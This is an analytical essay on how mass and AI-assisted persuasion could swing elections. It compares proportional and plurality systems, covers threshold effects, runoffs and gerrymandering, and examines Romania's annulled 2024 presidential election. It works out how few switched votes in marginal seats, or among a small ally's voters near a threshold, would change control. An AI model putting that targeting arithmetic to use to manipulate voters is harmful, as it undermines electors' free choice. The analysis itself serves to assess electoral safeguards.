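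A middling score may only mean that the model has little data on someone. Kalla and Broockman found that locating persuadable voters takes much more than large databases. Working America ran field experiments early in the 2016 race, looked for groups that had responded, and sent its canvassers back to people like them. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this gained 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition. That would be a very large improvement, but the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons, which need stronger assumptions than a randomized experiment. The average effect of the targeted canvassing across the presidential and Senate races in Ohio and North Carolina was too small to distinguish from zero.

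Targeting can also mean choosing which message each person sees. MIT News' *Study* describes an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues on two policies, a citizenship bill and universal basic income. They first tested many video advertisements on over 23,000 people, then showed another 5,000 either the best advertisement overall, a random one, or one that a model had picked to suit them. Matching the advertisement to one trait, such as party, was up to 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best one. Matching it to several traits added nothing, and the benefit of matching differed a good deal between the two policies.

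Writing the messages with AI does not clearly change this. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 tailored to a reader's traits were no more persuasive than its best general message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, by contrast, reports a small but consistent advantage for advertisements that match a reader's personality, equivalent to about 2,500 more people persuaded per 100,000. That figure is based on people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was, which are weaker evidence than a change in their opinions. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage.

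David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling widgets can see whether its advertisement led to a sale, whereas a campaign has trouble finding out how people voted. The secret ballot therefore gives some protection against targeting as well as bribery. Chatbots may weaken that protection because people tell them what they think, though what someone says in a chat doesn't reliably predict how they will vote.

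### Changing who votes

A campaign that can't change a partisan's mind may still affect whether that person votes. Overturning a result this way takes about twice as many people as getting voters to switch sides, because each person who turns out or stays home changes the margin by one vote instead of two. In the earlier example, 1,501 switchers could overturn the 3,000-vote lead. Without switchers, the campaign would need a combined 3,001 additional supporters who turn out and opponents who stay home.

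Even so, turnout can matter as much as switching, because more people start or stop voting than change parties. In the Post's analysis, 15 percent of Biden's 2020 voters and 11 percent of Trump's did not vote in 2024. In equal groups of 1,000 Biden voters and 1,000 Trump voters, the difference in switching would have moved the margin 40 votes towards Trump, and the difference in abstention would have moved it another 40. The analysis suggests that Harris made up for most of the votes she lost to abstention by winning people who had not voted in 2020, which would make switching more important than these figures alone imply.

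Neither party can count on the support of non-voters. KETR's *Trump still would have won in 2024* (2025) reports Pew's estimate that if every eligible American had voted, Trump would have won by 48 percent to 45, a wider margin than the actual one.

Even heavy advertising may do little to change turnout. Acronym's program cost $8.9 million, ran for eight months and showed its targets an average of 754 advertisements each, but average turnout did not change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, although the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

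Acronym spent about $5 for each person it targeted. If everyone in those two groups voted as they leaned, its side gained a net seven votes for every 2,000 people, at roughly $1,500 a vote. Aggarwal and colleagues could not measure whether anyone switched candidates, so this estimate leaves that out.

### Would a government want a divided public?

So far, campaigns have had to work with the existing split between the two sides. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models the split a ruling elite would choose to create if persuasion became cheap. In the model, polarization is highest when opinion is split 50–50.

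In each period the elite wants one of two policies, and it can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. Getting the policy it wants is worth *H*. Shifting the share of the public that supports a policy by *x* costs *kx²*, where *k* reflects how expensive persuasion is. (Kunievsky's proofs allow any convex cost, meaning that each further point costs more than the last. With this one, doubling the shift quadruples the cost.)

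In the last period, the elite has no future to plan for. If the majority already agrees with it, the elite does nothing. If not, it moves opinion to exactly 50 percent, as long as that costs no more than *H*. The furthest it will move opinion is therefore √(*H*/*k*).

If *H* is 1 and *k* is 25, the limit is 0.2, or 20 points, so the elite can overturn an opposing majority of up to 70 percent. If *k* falls to 6.25, the limit doubles to 40 points and the elite can overturn a majority of up to 90 percent. If *k* falls below 4, it can overturn any majority. Because of the square root, persuasion has to become four times cheaper to double the limit.

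Now add an earlier period, in which the elite doesn't know what it will want next. Suppose 60 percent of the public supports its current policy, and there is an even chance that it will want the opposite policy in the next period. With *k* at 25, and valuing future costs the same as present ones, it has two main options:

- **Do nothing.** It has a one-in-two chance of having to move opinion 10 points later, at a cost of 0.25. The expected cost is 0.125.
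- **Reduce support to about 56.7 percent now.** This costs 0.028 today and an expected 0.056 later, or about 0.083 in total.

The elite does better by paying to weaken support for its own policy. It never gains by moving opinion away from an even split, because doing so costs something now and makes it more expensive to change policy later.

When persuasion is cheaper, the elite also intervenes in cases where it would otherwise have left opinion alone. If 80 percent of the public supports its policy and *k* is 25, the elite does nothing. If *k* is 6.25, it lowers support to 70 percent. Kunievsky proves that the elite still moves opinion towards an even split when it looks ahead indefinitely, and that lower costs make each step larger.

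The result changes when two rival elites with opposite aims take turns in power. Suppose *k* is 25 again and the first elite has 65 percent support for the policy it wants. If it leaves opinion there, its rival will pay to move opinion 15 points and get the opposite policy. If the first elite raises support to 70 percent, the rival would have to spend everything it stood to gain, so it doesn't try. The extra 5 points cost the first elite about 0.06 and give it an even chance that the policy it has locked in is still the one it wants next time, which is worth 0.5.

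Kunievsky calls this position a "semi-lock". When *k* falls to 6.25, a majority has to reach 90 percent to be safe, and in this example the first elite would still pay 0.39 to get there, so cheaper persuasion makes the public more united. But once *k* is so low that no majority is safe, trying to build a safe one is pointless, and in Kunievsky's long-run simulations opinion converges on an even split again.

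### How realistic is this?

Kunievsky's results are mathematical proofs and simulations, with no estimate of *k* from real campaigns. How well they describe a real country depends on their assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

The most important assumption is probably that opinion stays where the elite leaves it. In the AI experiments, well under half of the effect remained after a month. In the 60 percent example, acting early would save the elite at most about 0.009 if 40 percent of a shift lasted until the next period, compared with 0.042 if all of it lasted. The elite would usually do better to wait until it needed the votes.

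In the model, the cost of persuasion also depends only on how far opinion has to move, not on who the voters are. Tipping an even split costs the same whether the two sides barely care or despise each other. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that this is wrong for general elections, where party loyalty makes even small shifts difficult. An even split reduces the distance opinion has to move, but affective polarization would raise *k*. The model fits a policy question without party labels better than it fits a choice between parties.

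In Kunievsky's model, only the elite in power can persuade the public in a given period, whereas real oppositions respond during the same campaign. The model's elite also has to be unsure which policy it will want later, because it benefits from a divided public by having more flexibility. A party with a fixed program has much less reason to weaken its own majority, and Kunievsky finds that the incentive shrinks when the elite is likely to keep preferring the current policy.

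The model gives a plausible reason why a government may gain from keeping the public divided if it expects to change course, faces weak opposition and can shift opinion for a long time. It gives little reason to expect the same of parties that compete in regular elections, where cheaper persuasion could leave the public either more or less divided.

### Do electoral systems affect polarization?

If polarization changes how easily persuasion can swing an election, an electoral system might matter indirectly by making people more or less polarized. Bormann and Golder's *Elections, Electoral Systems, and Electoral Integrity* reviews how this could work. Plurality voting and similar systems give small parties few seats, so voters and politicians gather in a few large parties, which have reason to compete for the center. Proportional representation (PR) lets smaller parties survive by appealing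 to a particular group. Studies generally find that parties are further apart ideologically under PR.

It does not follow that their supporters dislike each other more, and there is a reasonable argument that they dislike each other less. When one of two parties takes all the power, losing is more frightening. Under PR, parties often have to govern with former opponents, which may soften their supporters' views of each other. Bormann and Golder make the related point that electoral systems affect the stakes by concentrating or dividing power.

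The evidence is mostly correlational. Countries did not receive their electoral systems at random, and many new states in Africa and Asia adopted the majoritarian rules of Britain or France after independence. The number of parties depends on a country's social divisions as well as its rules. Differences between countries with and without proportional representation may therefore reflect their history or their society. Bormann and Golder compared the quality of elections under the two kinds of system and found no consistent difference on average across countries.

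Comparing the same country before and after a reform would be a better test, although countries often change their rules during political upheavals that could also affect polarization. For now, it is unclear whether adopting PR would make parties' supporters less hostile to each other, or whether less hostility would change how easily persuasion could swing elections.

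## Are proportional systems harder to swing than winner-take-all systems?

Suppose a country has one million voters in 100 equal districts, each of which elects one member by plurality. Party A holds 52 seats and party B holds 48. In each of A's three closest seats, A leads by 5,100 votes to 4,900, so B wins the seat if 101 voters switch from A to B. If 303 voters switched, 101 in each of the three districts, B would have 51 seats and a majority. Those voters are about 0.03 percent of the electorate.

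Suppose the same country elects its parliament by nationwide proportional representation, with 101 seats so that two parties can't tie. If A has 52 percent of the vote, B needs 20,001 voters to change sides, 66 times as many. B's campaign can look for those voters anywhere, but it can't win by persuading only a few hundred in the right places.

This arithmetic is the best reason to think that PR withstands persuasion better. The size of its advantage depends on the national lead, whether a small party is close to an electoral threshold, and how well the persuader can target voters.

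### When the advantage disappears

Plurality can also be the more secure system. If A has only 50.1 percent of the national vote, 1,001 switched votes are enough to overturn its majority under PR. If A won each of its three closest seats by 6,000 to 4,000, B would need 3,003 switched votes to win them under plurality, three times as many.

A threshold, or minimum vote share for winning seats, creates another weak point. Suppose a million people vote and the threshold is 5 percent. Party A gets 46.9 percent, its ally C gets 5.1 percent and B gets 48 percent. Under the D'Hondt method, a common formula for turning votes into whole seats, A and C together win 52 of the 101 seats. If 1,001 of C's voters switch to A, C falls to 49,999 votes, just below the threshold, and wins no seats. A and C still have 52 percent of the vote between them, but B now has 51 seats and A has 50.

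A campaign for B would therefore benefit from praising A to C's supporters. It is probably easier to persuade these voters to switch to A, a party on their own side of politics, than to cross to the other side.

| Situation | Voters who must switch |
|---|---|
| Plurality, campaign knows the three closest seats | 303 |
| Plurality, campaign knows they are among 20 seats | 2,020 |
| Plurality, campaign knows only which seats A holds | 5,252 |
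| PR, A on 52 percent | 20,001 |
| PR, A on 50.1 percent | 1,001 |
| PR, A's ally on 5.1 percent with a 5 percent threshold | 1,001 |

In *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (2026), Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues used real election results from Austria, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Argentina to calculate the smallest number of votes a campaign would have to move to win a chosen number of seats for one party, or to take them away. At thresholds that some party only just cleared, moving 0.25 percent of the votes would sometimes have gained the campaign's party an extra 4.4 percent, or even 12.5 percent, of all seats. In Israel's 2022 election, 0.25 percent of the votes was about 12,000.

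These are best cases for the attacker, who knows the final count in advance and can sway all voters equally easily. Simpler strategies often needed between 1.2 and 3 times as many votes, and occasionally over 6.5 times as many.

The damage also depends on how high the threshold is. A party that narrowly misses a 5 percent threshold loses about 5 percent of the seats. In the Netherlands, where the threshold is one 150th of the vote and parliament has 150 seats, a party that narrowly misses loses about one seat.

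Bredereck and colleagues propose another remedy, which gives anyone who voted for a party below the threshold a second choice among the parties above it. In the example, C's remaining voters would mostly pass their votes to A, and the attack would fail. They prove that this rule also makes the cheapest possible campaign very hard to compute. This gives only limited protection, because an attacker can succeed without finding the cheapest campaign. The rule would also help honest voters. In France's 2019 election to the European Parliament, a 5 percent threshold left more than 19 percent of voters without representation.

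### Finding the seats that decide

American parties know fairly well where the pivotal votes are. According to Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election*, Republicans kept the House of Representatives in 2024 by winning three districts by a combined 7,309 votes, out of nearly 148 million cast nationwide. The margins were 799 votes in Iowa's 1st district, 2,448 in Colorado's 8th and 4,062 in Pennsylvania's 7th. Switching 3,657 votes in those districts would have given Democrats the majority.

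Trump won the presidential popular vote that year by 1.5 points. To overturn a lead of that size in the national House vote, a campaign would have needed to switch roughly 1.1 million votes, about 300 times as many.

Outside groups spent $234 million on the ten closest House races of 2024, including nearly $14 million on the least expensive. Some of these seats are close repeatedly. One, in Iowa, was decided by six votes in 2020, when it had a different district number, and California's 13th district was decided by 584 votes in 2022 and 187 in 2024. Bormann and Golder explain the pattern by parties' incentives under each system. Under single-member plurality, parties gain from mobilizing voters only where the winner is in doubt, whereas under PR an extra vote is worth something in most districts.

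The parties still overlook some close races. According to Inside Elections, the national Democratic Party put little effort into two of 2022's five tightest contests. In 2024, national Republican groups largely ignored Nevada's 3rd district, which their party lost by 10,220 votes.

The Electoral College, which chooses the American president, has the same weakness on a larger scale. All but two states give all their electors to the statewide winner. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined margin of about 43,000 votes. If about 21,500 of his voters in those states had switched to Donald Trump, the two candidates would have tied at 269 electors each, despite Biden's national lead of about seven million votes.

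British general elections also depend on marginal seats, which a party holds by a small lead. Givi and colleagues note that Labour won several constituencies narrowly in 2017, and that some observers credit automated propaganda for those wins. Labour supporters had used bots to spread the party's messages on the dating app Tinder. The narrow margins make this explanation possible, but they are not evidence that the bots changed anyone's vote.

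The 2026 House election illustrates how aiming at marginal seats can fail. Democrats needed a net gain of only three seats. Parry (2026), in *Midterm Tracker Live Updates*, counted about 50 battleground contests, and ABC News' *These House races could determine which party is in control* (2026) rated 16 races as toss-ups. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Even if they had lost all 16 toss-ups, they would have held at least 242 seats, more than the 218 they needed. A persuader who targeted only those races could have flipped some seats but not control of the House.

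### Too few people to persuade

Concentrating on a few districts saves a campaign effort but limits how many people it can reach. In the earlier example, the campaign gained two votes that lasted until polling day for every 100 people it reached. At that rate, it would have to reach 5,050 people to gain 101 votes, just over half the voters in a district of 10,000.

Real districts are often much larger. The average House district in 2024 had about 340,000 votes. The campaign would have had to reach roughly 20,000 people in conversation in Iowa's 1st (about 6 percent of an average district) and 102,000 in Pennsylvania's 7th (30 percent). But in the Wisconsin texting campaign of 2026, fewer than 2 percent of recipients ended up in a conversation. At that rate, texting every voter in an average House district would lead to about 6,000 conversations and 120 lasting votes, fewer than the 400 needed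 even in Iowa's 1st.

Although 3,657 votes was a tiny number nationally, a campaign that relied on texting strangers would probably have failed to change them. Voters in these districts also heard from many other campaigns, which gave each side a chance to answer the other.

A company with a popular chatbot is in a different position because its users live everywhere. If it shifted all of them by the same amount, it would gain nothing from knowing which seats were close, and the outcome would depend on how far the whole country had to move. Democrats lost Pennsylvania's 7th by 1 point, the widest margin of the three seats. They would therefore have won the House if just over 0.5 percent of voters in every district had switched to them. Overturning a national lead of 1.5 points would require just over 0.75 percent of voters to switch.

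In the 2024 comparison, the advantage of proportional representation (PR) falls from about 300 times against a persuader who can target their efforts to 1.5 times against one who moves everybody a little. Plurality is much more exposed than PR to targeted persuasion, but may be only slightly more exposed to untargeted persuasion.

### Voters who influence each other

The calculations so far treat voters as if they never talked to one another. Two simulation studies try to include social influence, and both find that PR is generally harder to swing.

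In Givi and colleagues' model, each voter starts with a "natural" opinion, a set of numbers for how much they like each party. Voters interact with everyone whose opinion is close enough to theirs. Each voter's opinion ends up halfway between their natural opinion and the average opinion of the people they interact with, and they then vote for the party they like most.

An outside campaign shifts voters' natural opinions towards the runner-up. It starts in the state with the smallest majority, and with the voters there who are closest to switching. The measure of robustness is the share of voters the campaign must influence to change the national result.

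They ran the model on 1,500 invented countries with two parties. Each country had 16 to 20 states, with a random lead of up to 10 percent for one of the parties in each state. The researchers compared three systems:

- **Proportional representation.** Each state elects 3 to 15 members in proportion to its vote.
- **Winner-takes-all.** Each state has the same number of members, but they all go to its largest party, as in most of the Electoral College.
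- **Single representative.** Each state elects one member, whatever its population.

Proportional representation (PR) took the most effort to overturn in about 65 percent of the countries, winner-takes-all in about 25 percent, and the single-representative system in less than 10 percent. Each PR seat is easier to gain because it represents fewer votes, but the campaign has to gain more seats.

The result for single representatives is weak evidence about real plurality elections, because that system has only 16 to 20 seats in the whole country, while the other two average well over 100. A country that replaced PR with single-member districts would normally draw enough districts to keep its parliament about the same size. The comparison between PR and winner-takes-all is fairer because both have the same number of seats. PR still did better in that comparison most of the time.

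Givi and colleagues tested their model against US House elections from 2012 to 2020. They compared how often each district had changed parties with how easily it could be flipped in the model, and found a reasonably good correlation of 0.65. But they had given the model each district's partisan lean, so the test mostly supports the idea that close districts change hands more often. It cannot show whether proportional representation would have been harder to swing, because the House never used it.

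In the model, polarized electorates were also easier to sway when the two sides were evenly matched. Polarization leaves few voters near the middle, and they interact with fewer people who might steady their opinions. This is another reason to worry about close elections in divided countries, but only if campaigns can find the voters near the middle, which real campaigns have struggled to do.

With six parties, the researchers also tested proportional ranked voting. Voters in each state rank the candidates, and a winner's surplus votes and the votes of eliminated candidates pass to the next choice. This system was the most robust in 20 to 25 percent of countries and the least robust in about 30 percent, probably because a campaign could often find an efficient way to exploit the rankings. Ordinary PR was the most robust in roughly half to two-thirds of cases, depending on how widely voters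 interacted.

### Voters who copy each other

Raducha and colleagues use a simpler model of social influence. Their basic version has 10,000 voters, three parties and 100 districts with five seats each. At every step, a randomly chosen voter copies the party of a randomly chosen acquaintance, usually someone in the same district. Half a percent of the time, the voter picks a party at random instead.

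The researchers then add agitators, who never change their minds but whom others can copy. Without agitators, each party wins a third of the seats on average. When 26 of the 10,000 voters are agitators for one party, that party wins 60 percent of the seats under PR and 85 percent under a plurality rule that gives all five seats in a district to the largest party.

A real campaign is unlikely to have an effect nearly this large. In this model, a party needs about half of the vote to win 60 percent of the seats under PR, so the 26 agitators must have won over roughly 1,600 other voters, or about 60 each. The field experiments on American campaigns suggest that contacting 800 voters late in a general election persuades about one.

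Those experiments measured direct contact, so they may miss some additional influence through friends and family. But if opinions spread as easily as in the model, a few dozen committed activists could routinely produce landslides. The simulated voters have no lasting loyalties, and they keep copying each other until the electorate settles into a stable pattern, which may take much longer than a campaign. The model also has no agitators for the other parties.

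The difference between 60 and 85 percent is more informative. The same simulated electorate produced both results, so the gap comes from how each system turns votes into seats. Replacing the agitators with biased media gave a similar gap, with 56 percent of seats under PR and 77 percent under plurality. The published version, *Susceptibilities of Democratic Electoral Systems* (Raducha, Klamut and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that plurality is more susceptible to both agitators and biased media.

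Most of this magnification would also occur with honest persuasion. A party that won half the vote with better arguments would also get far more than half the seats. The simulation shows that plurality is more sensitive to changes in opinion, which is only indirect evidence that it is more open to manipulation.

### Larger districts

Raducha and colleagues also modelled two real parliaments. Poland elects the Sejm, the lower house of its parliament, by PR in 41 districts of 7 to 20 seats, with a 5 percent threshold. When agitators made up 0.22 percent of voters, their party won at most 61 percent of the seats under the three versions of PR tested and at least 83 percent under both versions of plurality, a difference of about 100 seats. Merging the 41 districts into 16 or even one made little further difference.

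Replacing India's single-member districts with 132 proportional districts, which would have about four seats each, hardly helped. With 0.34 percent agitators, their party's share of seats fell only from 82 to 74 percent. Using the 36 states and territories as districts worked better, and one national district worked best, although the researchers consider that unrealistic for a country of India's size.

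Calculations by Bredereck and colleagues support the same conclusion without relying on a theory of how opinions spread. Cutting the number of districts to a quarter could raise the number of votes needed to gain seats by more than 3.5 times, and the number needed to take seats away by almost six times. PR with only a handful of seats per district is close to plurality in practice, so a reform that kept districts small could cause much of the disruption of changing systems while adding little protection.

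### Does gerrymandering protect a majority?

Gerrymandering means drawing district boundaries to favor one party, usually by packing the other party's supporters into a few districts and spreading the favored party's supporters efficiently across the rest. In the two-party simulations by Givi and colleagues, gerrymandering made results harder to overturn.

The study compared states with evenly divided districts to gerrymandered versions of those states. In the milder version, one party had 52 percent of the natural support in all but one district and 42 percent in the remaining one. In the stronger version, the figures were 55 and 30 percent. A campaign had to influence more voters as the districts became more lopsided.

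The starting point partly explains this. When opinion is evenly divided in every district, almost any push will change the outcome, so nearly any lean toward one party makes the result more secure. In a state with five districts, a party that holds four of them by 52 to 48 loses its majority if just over 2 percent of voters switch in each of two districts, or about 0.8 percent of the state's voters. A map that spread the party's support more thinly to win more seats could make its majority easier to overturn.

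Gerrymandering is poor protection against mass persuasion. It secures a result by making votes in many districts matter less, which obstructs an honest opposition as much as a manipulative one. It can also keep a party in power after most voters have stopped supporting it. Gerrymandering is much harder with large proportional districts and impossible with a single national district.

Redrawing boundaries can briefly hinder persuaders, because past results become a less reliable guide to which seats are close. Parry reports that ten states voted in 2026 under different congressional maps than in 2024. Parties with good data can presumably estimate how the new districts would have voted in past elections, so any benefit is probably small.

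### Who governs after a proportional election?

Both simulations stop once parties have won their seats. Under PR, a single party rarely wins a majority, so several parties usually have to negotiate to form a government. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026), a tool for comparing voting systems, uses the position of the middle member of parliament as the outcome of a PR election. According to its documentation, this can be a poor guide to policy when parliament has many parties, because coalition bargaining determines who holds power.

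Coalition bargaining could make persuasion either more or less effective. Suppose party A has 48 of 101 seats, party B has 47, and a small party, C, has 6. Either large party can govern with C's support. Persuading 20,000 voters to switch from A to B would shift about two seats, leaving A with 46 and B with 49. C could still choose either, so the campaign might achieve nothing.

A persuader could get further by concentrating on C. Some parties ask their members to approve a coalition agreement. If C had 20,000 members and 55 percent of them favored governing with A, switching 1,001 of those supporters would defeat the deal. Members might be hard to persuade, since people who join parties usually have strong views. But there are few of them, and a campaign might find many of them through the party's online groups.

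Small parties can also gain influence out of proportion to their votes. Bormann and Golder describe the concern that a party needed for a majority can get concessions that most people oppose. A campaign that won such a party two or three extra seats could have a large effect on one policy.

The party in the middle of parliament helps moderate coalition governments, because it tends to be close to the median voter (the one with equal numbers of voters on either side) and often joins the government whichever coalition forms. The studies that Bormann and Golder review find little difference between PR and plurality in how far governments are from the median voter. This suggests that small parties do not usually pull governments far from public opinion, although an average could hide important exceptions on single issues.

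Proportional representation may also reduce the incentive to manipulate an election. Under plurality voting, a few thousand votes can change which party has complete control of government. A party that gains the same number under proportional representation often still has to share power, so the votes are worth less to it. This might discourage a domestic party from spending heavily on persuasion, but would do little to deter a foreign government that mainly wanted to cause division.

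### New parties

New parties can get started more easily under PR. A party with 5 percent support spread evenly across the country will probably win no seats in single-member districts, but it will win about 5 percent of the seats under nationwide PR with a low threshold.

This matters for parties that grow mainly online, because their followers may be scattered. In the 2023 Dutch election, a party could win a seat with one 150th of the vote, or about 70,000 voters, wherever they lived. AI could help a new party's founders write a program, answer questions and stay in touch with supporters at very little cost. Getting people's attention would be harder, as with other forms of synthetic persuasion. If two of every 100 people reached ended up voting for the party, it would need to reach about 3.5 million of the 10.4 million voters to win its first seat. A movement that already had a following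 could win one by reaching far fewer people.

A higher threshold would keep out more new parties, including honest ones, but it would also make it easier to push an established party out of parliament by persuading some of its voters to leave. A lower threshold would make it easier for a new party to win a seat or two. That seems the smaller risk as long as the larger parties can form a government without the newcomers. If neither side can govern without a new party, one or two seats may give that party considerable influence.

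### Do countries with PR have better elections?

If proportional representation (PR) made elections much more secure, we might expect countries that use it to have fewer problems. Bormann and Golder examined expert ratings of 199 democratic legislative elections held since 2012. The ratings covered 11 aspects of each election, including registration, campaign finance, the media and vote counting. The median rating was higher for PR on all 11, but only slightly.

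One part of the overall score also favors PR by design, because elections lose points when their rules disadvantage small parties, as plurality rules always do to some extent.

Bormann and Golder also used a second dataset, covering elections since 1945, which records specific problems such as government harassment of the opposition. PR elections had fewer problems on three of the four measures they examined, but none of the differences remained statistically significant once they accounted for countries' wealth or compared elections within the same region. Countries with PR are richer on average, and many are older democracies in Europe.

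These findings are compatible with the arithmetic, because most of the problems the experts rated are forms of malpractice, such as unfair registration or biased state media, rather than persuasion that changes votes in an otherwise fair election. A country could count every vote honestly and still have 3,657 voters decide who controls parliament. But the findings are a reason not to expect too much from PR. Its effect on the general quality of elections, if it has one, is too small to stand out among the other differences between countries.

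No one has directly compared the two systems by measuring how many votes the same persuasion effort changes in similar elections under each, and whether those votes change the government. So far, the case for proportional representation rests on vote arithmetic and models, while real election results show its weak points.

### What PR costs honest campaigners

Proportional representation mostly makes both manipulation and honest persuasion harder, so it does not do well on the test of whether a design hinders manipulation without equally obstructing honest argument. If A leads B by 52 percent to 48, an opposition with excellent arguments needs 20,001 people to change their minds, just as a manipulative one does. Under plurality, it could take power by persuading 303 people in the right districts.

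Proportional representation (PR) does spread the value of persuasion more evenly. Under plurality, convincing 10,000 people in safe seats may change nothing, because the same parties still win those seats. Under PR in the example, convincing them shifts about one seat wherever they live. An honest national campaign therefore wastes less effort, while a campaign that relies on finding a few pivotal districts loses its main advantage.

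The harder problem for proportional systems is correcting the results of manipulation. Bormann and Golder point out that single-party governments make it clearer to voters whom to hold responsible, and that a new majority can change policy quickly. Coalitions make responsibility less clear, and when several parties can block a change, existing policy tends to survive. This also makes it harder for a government that won through manipulation to enact its policies. If it does pass a law, though, its opponents may need to do well in more than one election to repeal it.

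## Do runoffs, ranked ballots or compulsory voting add protection?

Runoffs and ranked ballots can add protection in presidential elections, where proportional representation isn't an option because only one person can hold the job. Under either system, a candidate usually needs support from beyond a committed minority to win. Compulsory voting makes it harder to change who turns out, and it can be combined with any electoral system. None of these rules does much against a campaign that persuades people to switch between the two leading candidates. Runoffs and ranked ballots also add new points at which a few votes can change the result.

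The AI experiments described so far did not vary the voting rule, so we have to infer how well these rules would protect against synthetic persuasion from how they work and what happens in ordinary campaigns.

### A second look at a late surge

France and Romania elect their presidents in two rounds, with a runoff between the top two candidates two weeks after the first vote. A candidate who surges late and leads the first round with 23 percent must more than double that share to win. Journalists have two weeks to investigate the candidate's record and finances, and rivals know whom to answer.

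The delay also lets persuasive effects fade, though perhaps not by much, since more than a third of the effect of some AI conversations remained after a month. Scrutiny probably matters more. It should hurt a candidate who relied on false claims or hidden money more than an honest newcomer, so a runoff may filter out some manipulation while obstructing honest persuasion less.

The first round has no such safeguard. When several candidates have similar support, a few thousand votes can decide who comes second, and voters cannot reconsider the candidate who comes third. A late falsehood could eliminate a candidate before anyone has answered it. A campaign can also use the first round to choose its opponent by steering voters towards the rival it expects to beat most easily.

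### Romania's annulled election

Romania held the first round of its presidential election on November 24, 2024. Most polls had favored the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Instead Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom pollsters had barely noticed, came first with about 2.12 million votes, or 22.94 percent. Romania Insider reports that Elena Lasconi, a reformist, came second with 19.18 percent and Ciolacu third with 19.15 percent.

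Lasconi finished 2,740 votes ahead of Ciolacu. If 1,371 of her voters, about 0.015 percent of everyone who voted, had chosen him instead, he would have gone to the runoff in her place.

The Constitutional Court ordered a recount of all 9.4 million ballots and validated the result on December 2, according to ABC News' *Romanian constitutional court validates first round of presidential race after vote recount*. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about Georgescu's online campaign. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the court annulled the election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the annulment unprecedented in European constitutional history.

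Šlerka (2025), in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook*, reconstructs the campaign using leaked documents, prosecutors' statements and TikTok's reports. Prosecutors describe a network of more than 20,000 fake TikTok accounts that posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, and another 25,000 accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. TikTok reported removing a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. Real volunteers also took part, using a Telegram channel that supplied videos and advice on getting around TikTok's algorithm.

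Some of the promotion involved money Georgescu never declared. Prosecutors charged a businessman, Bogdan Peșchir, with 265 counts of bribing voters, largely through $879,000 in virtual gifts to TikTok streamers. About 130 other influencers believed they were promoting voter participation, in a campaign that an agency had commissioned for the National Liberal Party. Someone changed the hashtags, and hundreds of comments praising Georgescu appeared under the posts.

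This kind of fake engagement is a cheap way to buy reach, which is otherwise the expensive part of mass persuasion. Šlerka's colleagues paid less than three euros for 1,000 likes on a cat video, through a site that prosecutors linked to the campaign. Likes and comments can lead TikTok's algorithm to show a video to more people. Georgescu's account grew from about 20,000 followers to more than 540,000 in November, and his videos gained 52 million views in one week.

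According to the summary of the ruling in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), the court found that unlabeled advertising and misuse of the platforms' algorithms had distorted the contest, and that Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero. The court did not try to estimate how many votes this had changed. It also mentioned artificial intelligence, but the evidence in Šlerka's account concerns fake accounts and paid influencers, with no sign of persuasive conversations with AI.

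### The rerun

The authorities barred Georgescu from standing again, and AUR's leader, George Simion, became the main nationalist candidate. In the new first round, on May 4, 2025, Simion won almost twice as many votes as Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Dan beat the third-place candidate by just over 86,000 votes to reach the runoff, according to SpotMedia. Two weeks later, he won the runoff with 53.6 percent of the vote, a margin of more than 829,000 votes according to DW.

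The eventual winner was therefore much closer to losing in the first round than in the second. About 43,000 of his voters could have eliminated him by switching to the third-placed candidate, Crin Antonescu. In the runoff, nearly ten times as many would have had to switch to Simion to defeat him.

Dan's victory illustrates how a runoff can stop a front-runner with a large but limited following. It doesn't show whether voters would have reconsidered their support for Georgescu, because the annulment cancelled his runoff. The rerun wasn't a clean repeat of the first contest either. In *Dr. Tufiş*, an interview with Gultasli, the political scientist Claudiu Tufiş attributes Simion's surge partly to anger at the annulment.

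### Did manipulation decide the result?

Romania's presidential office argues that it did. In November 2026, the office responded to a report by AUR, conceding that the court's evidence had been incomplete but saying that later checks had confirmed it. Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*, quotes the office's main argument about the outcome, that a candidate polling at 3 percent two weeks before the election won 23 percent.

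The jump is striking but weak evidence. It would look the same if voters had discovered Georgescu late and liked him, or if pollsters had missed his supporters. Many voters were already discontented. *Electoral Bulletins of the European Union* shows the mainstream parties' combined share of the vote falling from 90 percent in 2008 to 61 percent in 2020, and Pop-Eleches (2024), in *Călin Georgescu’s unexpected rise changes Romanian politics*, attributes his rise to protest votes and record turnout abroad as well as TikTok. These explanations can all be partly right. The Loop's *How Călin Georgescu's TikTok tactics rewired Romanian politics* suggests that an illusion of popularity gradually produced real support.

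Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Ciolacu. If his extra votes came from non-voters and minor candidates, the manipulation campaign would have had to produce roughly that many to put him in the runoff. If it reached half of all voters, it would have needed to win over about 7.5 percent of them. That is far more than American political advertisements usually achieve, although canvassers gained about 11 points in Philadelphia's mayoral primary, where voters also had no party label to guide them.

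The campaign could much more easily have decided who came second. If it drew just 2,741 more votes away from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it put her in the runoff instead of him.

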